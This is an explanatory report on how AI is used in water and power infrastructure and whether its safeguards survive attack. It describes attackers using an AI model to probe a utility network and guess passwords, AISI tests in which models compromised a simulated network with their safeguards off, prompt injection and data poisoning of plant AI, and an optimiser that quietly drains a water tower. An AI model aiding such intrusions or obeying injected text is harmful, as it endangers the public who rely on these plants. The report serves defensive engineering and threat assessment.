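# Evidence That Safeguards on AI in Critical Infrastructure Work Under Attack

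## Where is AI used in critical infrastructure, and what safeguards surround it?

Critical infrastructure is the physical and virtual systems that a society needs for its vital functions, such as power, drinking water, transport, hospitals and banking. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) takes its definition from European Union policy, which covers systems essential to health, safety, security, or economic and social well-being. A 2022 EU directive names 11 such sectors. The United States lists 16, with separate entries for dams, chemical plants and nuclear reactors.

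An operator is the organisation that runs such a system, and its control-room staff are the people at the screens. Operators have automated their equipment for decades, but they now also use software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. They let some of this software forecast, advise and, in a few places, move equipment. A safeguard is any technical or human measure that prevents, limits, detects or repairs harm from an AI system. It is fairly easy to list an operator's safeguards but much harder to find out whether they would work against someone trying to defeat them, which depends on where the AI is in the plant and what it can reach.

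### From the sensor to the control room and back

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or operate physical equipment, as distinct from office IT. The basic unit of OT is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). In a loop that keeps chlorine at the right level in drinking water, for example, a sensor measures the concentration and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that controls equipment such as valves and pumps. The PLC compares the reading with a set point, the value the staff want, and speeds up or slows down the dosing pump. Then the loop repeats.

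A control server supervises the PLC. It collects the PLC's data at fixed intervals (NIST gives 5 seconds and 60 seconds as examples), stores the data and shows it on the control-room display. To raise the chlorine level, staff enter a new set point, the server sends it to the PLC, and the PLC adjusts the pump until the water reaches that level. The PLC will hold the water at whatever level it receives, unless an engineer has programmed a limit into it. Software that can write a set point can therefore change the chlorine level without any direct connection to the pump.

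Engineers usually draw these layers as a stack called the Purdue model, with the physical equipment at the bottom and the business offices at the top. The examples of AI in the table come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and security agencies in six other countries.

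| Purdue level | What sits there | Examples of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, pumps, valves | None running; the devices produce data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control servers and displays for one process | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble |
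| 3: site-wide supervision | Databases of past readings, support systems for the whole site | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to control-room staff |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT | Language models and agents for office work, analysis of plant and office data together |

Many plants once had an air gap, meaning no connection, between level 3 and level 4. Demand for plant data ended this separation. According to SANS, a security-training organisation, administrators connected the two levels through firewalls and a buffer zone, intended to keep office machines from communicating directly with plant machines.

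The model dates from an earlier generation of technology, and AI makes it even less accurate. CISA notes that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. Such a device belongs at level 1 of the model but connects directly to its vendor's cloud, bypassing every layer in between. An operator who relied on the device's level to judge the AI's exposure would misjudge it.

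### Kinds of AI and levels of authority

Four kinds of AI are relevant here. A predictive model turns readings into an estimate, such as tomorrow's water demand or the chance that a bearing will fail. A learned optimiser searches for the settings that meet a goal with the fewest resources, such as the combination of pumps that maintains pressure using the least electricity. A language-model assistant answers requests in ordinary language, and the same question can produce different answers because developers usually build some randomness into these models. An agent is software that works through several steps and starts actions on its own, often using a language model.

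CISA finds that predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the plant. That division is already becoming less strict. *마키나락스, 수돗물 생산 현장에 생성형 AI 심는다* (이, 2026), a June 2026 ZDNet Korea article, describes a project by the company MakinaRocks to add generative AI to the autonomous-operation systems of 44 South Korean water plants, on networks closed to the outside.

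The kind of AI matters less to safety than its level of authority, meaning what the operator permits it to do. There are four levels:

- **Read data only.** The AI produces forecasts or reports and proposes no action on the plant.
- **Advise.** The AI recommends an action, and staff carry it out themselves if they agree. Power Magazine describes an agent of this type that searches 30 years of grid data for reliability risks and writes a report, while control-room staff keep all critical decisions.
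- **Act after human approval.** The AI prepares a command, and nothing moves until a person accepts it.
- **Act by itself.** The AI's output goes straight to the equipment.

Sharma and Pursiainen use slightly different categories, based on what the human does. Their "human-in-the-loop" mode matches action after approval. They divide independent action into "human-on-the-loop" operation, where a supervisor watches and can interrupt, and full automation, where no human is routinely involved. They accept full automation for jobs such as balancing electrical load within milliseconds, where people are too slow, provided that other safeguards assure safety. In their fourth mode, "human-in-command", people set the goals and limits within which the AI works. This mode can be combined with any of the other three.

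An AI system with little authority can do less direct harm, but it can still cause harm when people act on its output. Santee Cooper, a public power and water utility in South Carolina, is adopting a Google weather model to improve its demand forecasts. In an article in Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*, its chief financial officer said that a one-degree forecast error makes a difference of about 100 megawatts, and that emergency power can cost up to $100,000 an hour if the utility is caught short. The weather forecast doesn't control any equipment, but someone who could shift it by a degree on a freezing day could still do expensive damage.

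### What operators run in 2026

Most AI in critical infrastructure is used for forecasting or maintenance. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) lists demand forecasting and ranking maintenance jobs as the typical uses in electricity, and *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) adds inspections, outage modelling and customer service. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI to find equipment problems before they affect customers. The New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone data and manage the vegetation around its lines.

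The industry's stated plans are similarly modest. *Electric utilities can use AI to improve service*, from Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative, summarises a private meeting of about 70 executives and engineers from utilities, technology companies and grid operators in Europe and the United States. The participants distinguished productivity tools, such as document search, from operational AI, which they thought needed more caution. They agreed that the near-term opportunity was to help engineers and control-room staff work faster, without replacing them.

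Direct control is rarer, and the clearest case is in South Korean drinking water. K-water, the state water corporation, completed a pilot at its Hwaseong plant in April 2022 and then extended the system to its other large plants. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025), a presentation by a K-water employee, gives their number as 43 and describes how the system works. Sensors feed a real-time database. Every one to five minutes, models trained on one to three years of plant data use the readings to calculate new values for valve openings, chemical doses and equipment schedules. For coagulant, which makes dirt clump together and settle, the software sorts the incoming water into one of ten types, predicts the right dose with a regression model and adds it automatically. Previously, staff ran a laboratory test, consulted a reference table and set the dose by hand, which took more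 than 30 minutes when the water changed suddenly.

Shin lists the plant's models as random forests and nearest-neighbour methods, which are standard techniques and very different from a frontier language model. Hwaseong is unusual because the models' output reaches the equipment. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government, in notes on the plant, describes human involvement in chemical dosing as minimal and gives a staff of 25, working in teams of four, for a plant that can treat 260,000 cubic metres a day. The Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from an infrastructure certification scheme, counts it as a benefit that the plant adjusts to muddy water after heavy rain without relying on manual intervention. This is a real benefit, but it also means the plant depends most on the model during a storm, when the water is changing fastest.

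*수자원공사, 베트남에 제2호 AI 정수장 기술 수출…하노이 송둥정수장 도입* (주, October 2026) reported that K-water had sold its AI water treatment technology to a waterworks in Hanoi, its second such sale in Vietnam after one in Ho Chi Minh City. The City of Busan plans to introduce autonomous operation as part of a plant reconstruction due to finish in 2029. Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* reported that a South Korean research institute demonstrated its own autonomous treatment control in December 2025.

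It is uncertain how much direct control AI has elsewhere. New York's utility regulator, which in September 2026 ordered utilities to file an inventory of every AI use, wrote that the "actual extent and scope" of AI in their operations was unclear. Since even a regulator with legal powers over these companies did not know, published examples are a weak guide to the total, and "rare" here means "rarely reported".

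### An invented waterworks

Real plants publish little about their limits and margins, so a small invented waterworks with round numbers is more useful for working out what a safeguard has to do. The invented plant is similar to Hwaseong but less than a hundredth of its size.

Treated water flows at a steady 80 cubic metres an hour through a 400-cubic-metre tank. A dosing pump adds chlorine where the water enters. The tank is well mixed, so the water leaving has the same chlorine concentration as the water inside. On average, water spends 400 ÷ 80 = 5 hours there. Since the flow replaces only a fifth of the tank's volume each hour, a wrong dose changes the concentration in the outgoing water gradually. Other pumps then lift the water to a tower that holds 2,000 cubic metres when full, enough for 25 hours of supply at the usual rate.

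The normal chlorine concentration is 1 milligram per litre, and the illustrative upper safe operating limit is 4. The dosing pump can raise the concentration to 10, two and a half times that limit, so its size alone does not protect anyone. Ignoring chlorine decay, the pump adds 80 grams an hour at the normal dose and 800 at full output. An operator might have good reasons for buying a pump with spare capacity, such as dirty water that uses up chlorine quickly, but an attacker could use that capacity too.

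An AI system on a level 3 server sets the pump schedules and the chlorine dose. It acts by itself, sending new set points through the control server to the PLCs every few minutes.

### Five safeguards and three kinds of evidence

Five kinds of safeguard can protect the people who drink the water from that AI system. Limits on harm keep the process within safe bounds whatever the AI outputs; for example, a PLC program can refuse any dose above the ceiling. Human override lets control-room staff disable the AI and run the plant by other means. Monitoring lets staff detect AI failures or tampering early enough to act. Supply-chain assurance covers the models, data and software that the operator buys and cannot inspect as closely as its own work. Recovery restores the service, and then trustworthy copies of the systems behind it, after the other four safeguards have failed.

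For each of these an operator can hold evidence of three kinds, and they differ a great deal in what they are worth. Take the PLC limit of 4 milligrams per litre:

- **Evidence that the safeguard exists** might be a line in the PLC program, an engineering drawing or a supplier's certificate.
- **Evidence that it works in normal conditions** might be a test in which staff enter a dose of 6 on a quiet morning and the PLC rejects it, or a year of records with no reading above the ceiling.
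- **Evidence that it works under attack** requires skilled testers who start with the access an intruder on the AI server would have, and who try by any route to get the water above 4. They might go after the limit itself, or the sensor reading on which the PLC relies.

A safeguard's good results in normal conditions do not carry over to an attack, because an attacker can deliberately choose inputs that would rarely occur by accident. Suppose a filter stops 9,999 of every 10,000 faulty commands. If the AI accidentally produces ten faulty commands a year, one gets through about every thousand years. But an attacker who finds a command that passes can send it the same day and again the next.

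Backup equipment has the same weakness. NIST notes that supervisory control systems usually have a lot of redundancy, but warns that it may not be enough against a malicious attack. For example, two chlorine sensors will rarely break in the same hour, but an intruder on their shared network can falsify the readings from both.

Most of what K-water has published about its AI plants is evidence from normal conditions. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* reports savings of more than 4% on chemicals and more than 5% on electricity, and 96% accuracy for the cameras that watch for fires, falls and intruders. The Blue Dot Network reports higher savings at Hwaseong, 14% on chemicals and 10% on electricity. These figures suggest that the system does its daily job, though the gap between the two sets of savings is a reason not to treat either as precise. None of them measures what happens to the chlorine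 dose when someone feeds the models false readings. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, so many operators may lack even normal-conditions evidence for their own AI.

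## What attacks must the safeguards withstand?

The waterworks faces three threats: attackers may use AI to break into the plant, they may manipulate the AI that the plant already runs, or that AI may go wrong without any attacker. A measure that deals with one of these can be useless against another. For example, unplugging the plant's AI would not stop intruders who use AI, and a firewall would not fix a model that has learned the wrong thing.

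*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency, also separates attackers' use of AI from attacks on AI. But Thapa and colleagues object that such categories explain little about how a failure spreads, because one incident can fall into several of them. Real attacks will probably mix the threats. An operator still has to test against each threat, because each starts from a different place in the plant.

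### Attackers who use AI against infrastructure

In August 2026, CISA, the FBI, the National Security Agency, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. They warned that attackers were searching the internet for Siemens controllers in the United States that owners had left exposed or poorly protected. The most targeted sectors were manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities. The attackers exploited default or weak passwords and ran scripts disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, which AI had written from public information. These scripts could read and change a controller's memory, settings and program.

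The last of these is a problem for the waterworks because its limit of 4 milligrams per litre is a few lines in a PLC program. Someone who can rewrite the program can delete the limit without touching the AI. The targeted models also include Siemens' F-series safety controllers. Engineers use these in safety systems, the separate equipment that brings a process to a safe state when it crosses a limit.

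The agencies call the threat active, but the activity they describe is reconnaissance and preparation. They assess that the attackers were probably studying particular facilities and refining their methods against particular controller models in order to disrupt plants later. The agencies saw the attackers write data to controllers as well as read it, possibly as a test or as groundwork for an attack. They report no confirmed destruction. They also warn that owners who give suppliers remote access may not realise that their controllers are exposed.

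*AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes one intrusion in more detail. In January 2026 an unknown attacker broke into the office network of a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico and used Anthropic's Claude to explore it. The attacker had not set out to reach plant equipment and showed no real knowledge of it. Within hours Claude found a server that connected the office network to the plant's control systems and rated it a valuable target. Claude read the vendor's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos saw no evidence that the attacker got into the control systems.

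The attack failed at a login page with a single password, a weak barrier to rely on. Dragos concludes that prevention alone will become less effective and that operators also need to detect intruders inside their plants. Dragos sells products that do this, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but it also plays down the more alarming claims. It has not observed attackers using autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure, and it found no new techniques against industrial equipment in this case. The attacker instead gained time and expertise, with one piece of attack software going from basic to professional in two days.

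By late 2026 government agencies were reporting many more attacks with AI. On 5 December the FBI published *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026); "Super Intelligence" is the term an executive order prescribes for AI. The FBI warned that since at least October attackers had run AI-enabled campaigns worldwide against several critical infrastructure sectors, in which it includes government and law enforcement. It also described a broader shift towards largely automated attacks. Skinner notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) that the FBI named neither victims nor culprits, but that CISA had said earlier that week it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some of them on infrastructure organisations. The activity the FBI describes, such as guessing passwords and probing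 cloud logins, takes place in office IT. The warning is evidence that attackers may reach the edge of a plant's systems sooner, but it includes no case of attackers operating plant equipment.

In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) writes that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining cheap AI models with software written for authorised security testing. These tools work faster than people, search exhaustively and learn immediately from failed attempts. But the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were "new or novel", and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The tools were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that this might not last.

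An automated search can find in minutes a default password on a PLC that may have done no harm for ten years because nobody looked for it. Software flaws are also being discovered faster. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the NCSC's chief executive, the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. A plant that can update its machines only during a planned shutdown may run for months with publicly known flaws.

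### How far the UK's network test applies

In December the NCSC used much stronger language in a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had just published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before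 in its test networks.

This does not contradict the NCSC's November finding, which concerned the tools that attackers were already using. AISI measured what the strongest models can do under particular conditions, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out:

- **AISI switched off the models' own safeguards**, the training and filters that make them refuse or limit help with hacking. Public users don't get the models in this state. An operator, however, has no way to check what restrictions an attacker's model has.
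- **Nobody was defending the network.** It had automated security measures but no team watching and responding, so the test could not show whether the models would have escaped notice.
- **A setup error gave the models extra access** to internal systems at the start. They had no login details, but in effect they began as intruders who already had a foothold.

The network also had no cloud systems or real users. It imitated office IT, so the result can't show how the models would do against PLCs. The result does suggest that a capable attacker may take over the waterworks' office network within about a day, so the safeguards around the plant should not depend on that network staying secure.

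### Attackers who manipulate the operator's AI

An attacker who wants to turn a plant's own AI against it has four main routes, and some of them require very little access.

**False sensor data** misleads the AI about the state of the plant without changing the AI itself. The attacker needs to alter readings at the sensor, on the network or in the database that the AI reads, but doesn't need to know how the model works. Suppose the waterworks' chlorine sensor shows only a quarter of the true concentration. The AI's target is 1 milligram per litre, so when the sensor shows 0.25, the AI raises the dose until it shows 1. The water then contains 4 milligrams per litre, the upper safe limit. If the sensor showed slightly less than a quarter, the water would exceed the limit even though the reading matched the target.

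Falsifying a sensor reading weakens monitoring most, because alarms and staff often rely on the same reading as the AI. It can also defeat a badly chosen limit. A cap on the measured concentration fails when the reading is false, but a cap on the pump's speed still works because it doesn't use that reading.

**Hostile text** works against language-model assistants. These models receive their instructions and the documents they read as one stream of text, and they cannot reliably tell the two apart. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in a document the assistant will read. The FBI gives emails, vendor invoices and customer support tickets as examples of such documents. The attacker needs only an address where the operator accepts mail, not an account or existing access to the network.

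The harm an attack can cause depends on how much authority the assistant has. The FBI recommends that any system that reads untrusted material be unable to make payments, modify records or change settings unless a person validates the action. This safeguard depends on that person's judgment. Thapa and colleagues describe a scenario in which an attacker tampers with one of the sources that a grid operator's assistant consults. During an emergency, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks consistent with procedure. A tired member of staff with incomplete information accepts it, so the approval step fails to stop the action even though it works as designed.

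**Poisoned data or updates** change the model itself. Data poisoning means tampering with training or reference data so that a model later behaves as the attacker wishes. The attacker needs access to an upstream source, such as a dataset, a model repository or a vendor's update service, and has to act well before the harm occurs. The poisoned data can also come from the plant itself. K-water's models learn from one to three years of the plant's readings, so someone who can falsify readings at a plant like that this year can influence next year's model.

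Model tampering mainly challenges supply-chain assurance, because a poisoned model may arrive in a properly signed update from a supplier the operator trusts. If that supplier sends the same update to 40 plants, all 40 receive the poisoned model. Recovery is also harder, because last month's backup may contain the same model.

**Stolen credentials** let an attacker bypass the AI model. The waterworks' AI sends set points through an account on the control server, and anyone who has that account's password or digital key can send them too. The FBI reports that attackers are hijacking accounts that belong to software because activity on these accounts blends into normal operations. Monitoring is weak against this attack because the control server receives a valid command from a familiar account. Human override may also fail, because the attacker can keep sending commands if staff shut down the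 AI program but leave its account active. The FBI advises operators to replace permanent credentials with short-lived ones that permit only specific tasks.

### An AI that fails with no attacker

Some failures happen without an attacker. Thapa and colleagues list several ways in which people lose effective authority over an AI system, including objectives that don't match what the operator wants, bad handovers between AI and staff, and decisions made too fast for anyone to question. Guidance from the NCSC and its partners in four other countries raises similar concerns about agents, including too much access to tools and data, unpredictable behaviour, and actions too fast for people to review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

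An ordinary failure at the waterworks could begin with the operator telling the AI to minimise the electricity bill. The AI learns to let the water tower run down during the day and refill it at night, when power is cheap. The bill falls and nothing has broken, but by evening the tower holds only 400 cubic metres. If the pumps that fill it fail then, the water will last 5 hours instead of the 25 staff were counting on.

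Errors of this type are systematic. An optimiser whose instructions omit something important can exploit the omission every day. An operator who assumes the AI makes only occasional, unrelated mistakes will underestimate the risk.

Limits that withstand an intruder in control of the AI server also cover much of the threat from a faulty AI. The intruder could send any set point that the AI could, so a limit that holds for every possible set point holds against both. Monitoring and recovery that work against an intruder can fail against a faulty AI. Software that looks for strange logins will find none, and restoring the AI from a clean backup restores the flaw. Staff are also less likely to question a system that has been right for a year.

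### A threat description for the waterworks

Testers can check the claim that the dose limit holds under attack only if it specifies the attacker. One team might start with an ordinary office account, work for two weeks and never reach the PLC, while another might start with the password for reprogramming the PLC and delete the limit in minutes. These results don't conflict, because the teams were playing different attackers. The claim is false if it covers every conceivable attacker, since someone standing in the plant could pour in the chlorine by hand, and no test can ever count against it if it covers only the attackers that the limit happens to stop.

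AISI's experience shows how much such details matter. After the setup error, AISI decided to use two separate starting points in its next test, one outside the network and one inside it, to distinguish breaking in from moving around afterwards. The attacker's tools matter just as much. A company that had tested a network like Zero Energy with GPT-5.6 Sol might well have called it secure, but a few months later two newer models got through every time. The FBI says that conventional penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in, measure resilience only against attackers who work at human speed.

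An operator therefore needs a threat description, a written statement of the attacker that a safeguard must withstand. It should carry a date, and the operator should write it before the test. Otherwise it is tempting to decide afterwards that the successful attacker was unrealistic. The waterworks' description could look like this:

| Item | Threat description, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Access | Remote, starting from the AI server, which can send messages to the control server |
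| Already compromised | The AI server, including the model, its stored data and the account that sends set points; also one chlorine sensor, whose readings the attacker can falsify |
| Not yet compromised | The control server, the PLCs and the computer that programs them; the attacker may try to take over any of these |
| Knowledge | Everything about the plant and its safeguards except passwords |
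| Tools | The most capable AI models available on the date of the test, without restrictions on hacking |
| Aim | To get the water leaving the tank above 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre, or to cut off the supply |
| Time | 30 days of unnoticed preparation, then action at any hour |
| Excluded | Physical entry to the site and help from staff |

The description starts at the AI server because the evidence gives little reason to trust the office network, and because testers who spend their time breaking into that network learn nothing about the chlorine limit. Starting there also covers several routes of attack, since poisoning the model, stealing its account and fooling it with hostile text all result in a stream of harmful set points from a trusted source.

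The threat description assumes that the attacker knows how the plant works, because lacking that knowledge is no longer much of an obstacle. The Monterrey attacker had no useful knowledge of industrial equipment, and Claude supplied it. The attacker's aim can stay the same as in older threat descriptions. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC thinks AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

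Thirty days is a judgement, but it is a long time for an attacker that runs continuously. At the 15.4-hour median from AISI's test, a single copy of GPT-6.2 Astra could make 46 complete attempts in that time, for about $7,700 in total. A plant's network is different from the one AISI built, so these numbers are a poor guide to how many attempts would succeed, but the price seems unlikely to deter many attackers.

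The waterworks could assume an even stronger attacker, one who has also taken over the control server and can reprogram every PLC. No limit in the PLC software could then pass the test, so the operator would need protection that no network message can change, such as a smaller dosing pump.

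## How can the harm an AI system can do be limited?

Under the waterworks' threat description, the attacker controls the AI server, so the operator has to assume that any command from it may be hostile. The operator can still limit how much a hostile command can do, and how quickly.

Suppose the attacker sets the dosing pump to full output. Let C be the chlorine concentration in the tank in milligrams per litre, u the concentration of the water entering it after dosing, and t the time in hours. Since the flow replaces a fifth of the tank's volume each hour, the concentration changes at the rate

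dC/dt = (u − C) ÷ 5

The concentration in the tank starts at 1 and full output makes u equal to 10, so C(t) = 10 − 9e^(−t/5). The concentration is 2.6 after one hour and reaches the limit of 4 after 5 × ln(1.5), or about 2.0 hours. This is the plant's time to harm, which is the time from the start of a fault or attack until the process leaves its safe operating limits if nobody acts. A safeguard has to act within those two hours or make the rise impossible.

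### A trusted controller behind an untrusted one

Runtime assurance is a simple, checked mechanism that watches a complex controller and takes over before the process crosses its safe limits. A widely used form is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while a system was running. An AI model that nobody can fully verify poses much the same problem as an untested controller. Simplex has three parts:

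- **The untrusted controller** performs best but comes with no guarantee. At the waterworks this is the AI.
- **The trusted controller** is simple enough for engineers to verify. Here it could be a PLC program that holds the pump at 80 grams an hour, the normal dose.
- **The monitor** decides which of the two runs the plant.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the trusted controller doesn't have to match the AI's performance. A fixed dose wastes chlorine on some days and is too weak on others, but it brings the tank back towards 1 from any higher concentration. A second copy of the AI would be a much worse backup, because an input that fools one copy will usually fool the other. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicate systems remain vulnerable to shared design faults, which is why Simplex pairs different methods.

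In each cycle, the AI proposes a command, and the monitor calculates where that command could take the plant before the next chance to intervene. If the trusted controller could still recover from there, the monitor passes the command on. Otherwise, it switches control to the trusted controller and returns control to the AI once the plant is safe again by a comfortable margin. CISA recommends the same arrangement in general terms, with mechanisms that return an AI-run process to traditional automation or manual operation and thresholds for when to use them.

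Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, describe the switching rule in terms of the states from which the trusted controller is guaranteed to recover. Call that set R. Let x be the plant's present state, u the AI's command and τ the longest delay before a switch can take effect. The AI keeps control only while

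Reach(x, u, τ) ⊆ R

where Reach means every state the plant could get to within that delay. It isn't enough for the plant to be safe now. A car ten metres from a wall is undamaged, but at motorway speed its brakes can't save it.

At the waterworks, the monitor can assume the worst command, full dose, and calculate whether the tank would stay at or below 4 milligrams per litre until the switch takes effect. It would if C ≤ 10 − 6e^(τ/5), where C is the current concentration and τ is the delay in hours. The monitor has to switch at 3.69 milligrams per litre if the delay is 15 minutes, and at 2.67 if it is an hour. At 2.0 hours the threshold falls to 1, the normal concentration, so the AI could never safely have control.

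### Correcting commands instead of switching

A safety filter leaves the AI in charge but changes any dangerous command, as little as possible. It usually relies on a control barrier function, written h(x), which is positive inside the safe limits and zero at their edge. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

where α is a positive number the engineer chooses. In words, the plant may approach the edge only at a speed that shrinks with the remaining distance, and at the edge it may not approach any further.

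For the tank, h is 4 − C, and the condition becomes u ≤ C + 5α(4 − C). With α at 1 per hour, the AI may use the pump's whole range when C is 1, but may dose at only up to 8 when C is 3 and up to 4 when C is 4. With α at 0.2, C cancels out and the condition is u ≤ 4. This stricter filter is a fixed cap on the dose, so it needs no chlorine reading.

Most plants are more complex than this, and Jäger and colleagues describe finding a valid barrier function for a complex system with limited actuators as an open problem. The calculation of the smallest correction can also take too long, or have no solution, just when the plant needs it. They also discuss blending, in which the trusted controller's share of the command grows as the plant nears danger, but the two controllers' commands can then cancel each other out. Under attack, blending leaves a hostile AI with some influence even when the plant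 is close to the limit.

### How an attacker can undermine the guarantee

Having the three parts of Simplex does not by itself guarantee safety. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists what the safety case still has to examine, including sensors, power, processors and communications that the parts share. The safety case must also show that the monitor detects hazards early enough and that the fallback can keep the system safe. For the waterworks, the safety case depends on four assumptions.

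The figure of 2.0 hours depends on the plant model being correct, including its flow of 80 cubic metres an hour. But the AI also schedules the pumps and so can change the flow. If an attacker halved the flow, the same 800 grams an hour would go into half as much water, and the time to harm would fall to 1.7 hours. A monitor still set for the normal flow that switched at 3.69 would let the tank reach about 4.1.

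The monitor depends on accurate sensor readings. If it relied on the falsified sensor, which shows a quarter of the true concentration, a monitor set to switch at a reading of 3.69 would switch only at a true concentration of 14.8. The pump cannot reach that concentration, so the monitor would never switch.

The trusted controller can limit harm only if it works when it is needed as a backup. It is a program in a programmable logic controller (PLC), and the scripts that US agencies described in August 2026 could change such programs. An attacker with 30 days to prepare could disable the backup long before sending a harmful dose, and operators might not notice because the backup rarely runs.

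**The safeguard works only if the switch happens in time.** An attacker can delay the switch by overloading the network or the monitor's processor. If the delay grows from 15 minutes to an hour while the threshold stays at 3.69, the tank reaches 4.8.

Jäger and colleagues found that their monitor on a mobile robot took 0.028 milliseconds on average to make a decision and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, under 10% of the control period. The worst case was nearly 150 times the average, so an operator should ask a supplier for the worst-case time. They tested the design first on the robot's equations, then in a detailed simulation and finally on hardware, where it shielded a controller trained by imitation. The system remained safe when they injected faults.

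The test is good evidence that the switching logic can run on a small computer and cope with faults. It is weak evidence about attackers, who, unlike injected faults, can study the monitor and try something else when an attack fails. The robot's timing matters less for a chlorine tank, which takes hours to become dangerous. The tank's sensor and PLC program are more likely weak points.

### Limits that no message can change

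The waterworks could replace its dosing pump with one that delivers at most 240 grams an hour, or 3 milligrams per litre at the normal flow. Full output would then give C(t) = 3 − 2e^(−t/5), which never exceeds 3. No AI command, false reading or rewritten PLC program can change the pump's limit.

The alternatives depend on more of the plant being intact. Suppose a PLC rule stops the existing pump when the chlorine reading reaches 3.69. With the falsified sensor, even a true concentration of 10 reads as 2.5, so the pump keeps running and the water passes 4 after 2.0 hours, just as it would without the rule. A PLC rule that holds the pump to 30% of its speed gives the same 240 grams an hour without using the sensor, but someone who can reprogram the PLC can remove the rule.

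| Limit | AI commands full dose | Chlorine sensor also falsified | PLC also reprogrammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLC stops the pump at a reading of 3.69 | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| PLC holds the pump to 30% of its speed | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Pump cannot exceed 240 grams an hour | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The table assumes normal flow. If the flow fell below 60 cubic metres an hour, 240 grams of chlorine an hour would be enough to take the water above 4 milligrams per litre. The operator can prevent this with a mechanical flow switch, wired directly into the dosing pump's power supply, that cuts the power when the flow falls below 70 cubic metres an hour. An attacker could then stop the dosing by slowing the flow, so the plant also needs a separate alarm for low chlorine.

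The attacker's other aim, cutting off the supply, needs a separate limit, because the AI could leave the tower's pumps off until the tower was empty. A hard-wired float switch that starts those pumps whenever the tower falls to 1,200 cubic metres would keep 15 hours of water in reserve, as long as the pumps work. The switch would also have kept the harmless-looking optimiser from letting the tower run down to 400 cubic metres every evening.

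### When attackers reach the safety system

A refinery relies on a separate safety system to shut the process down, because fitting a smaller pump wouldn't make it safe. Standards grade such equipment by how dependable it must be. The same idea extends to AI. Sharma and Pursiainen cite an ISO technical report that covers non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. This protection depends on keeping the safety system out of the attacker's reach, which failed in one case in 2017.

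The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes an attack on a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The attackers moved from the office network through the OT network to the safety system, which used Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers. They installed malware, now known as Triton, that altered the controllers' built-in software while it was running. Several controllers detected an anomaly, and the plant shut down safely. The investigation of the shutdown uncovered the attackers. CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* adds that the plant, which it calls a refinery, stayed shut for several days. Fortune (2022) reported that US prosecutors later charged a programmer at an institute affiliated with Russia's defence ministry.

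The safety controllers detected something wrong, but according to the FBI, they did so because the malware had bugs. The malware gave the attackers complete remote control of the safety system, so with better code they could have left the plant running without protection. Operators can rely on such mistakes even less now that attackers, like the one in Monterrey, use AI to improve their software.

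The attackers also broke into a file server after the August shutdown to find out how the plant had responded. An adaptive attacker studies a safeguard and changes method to defeat it, so a safeguard that stopped the first attempt may not stop the next.

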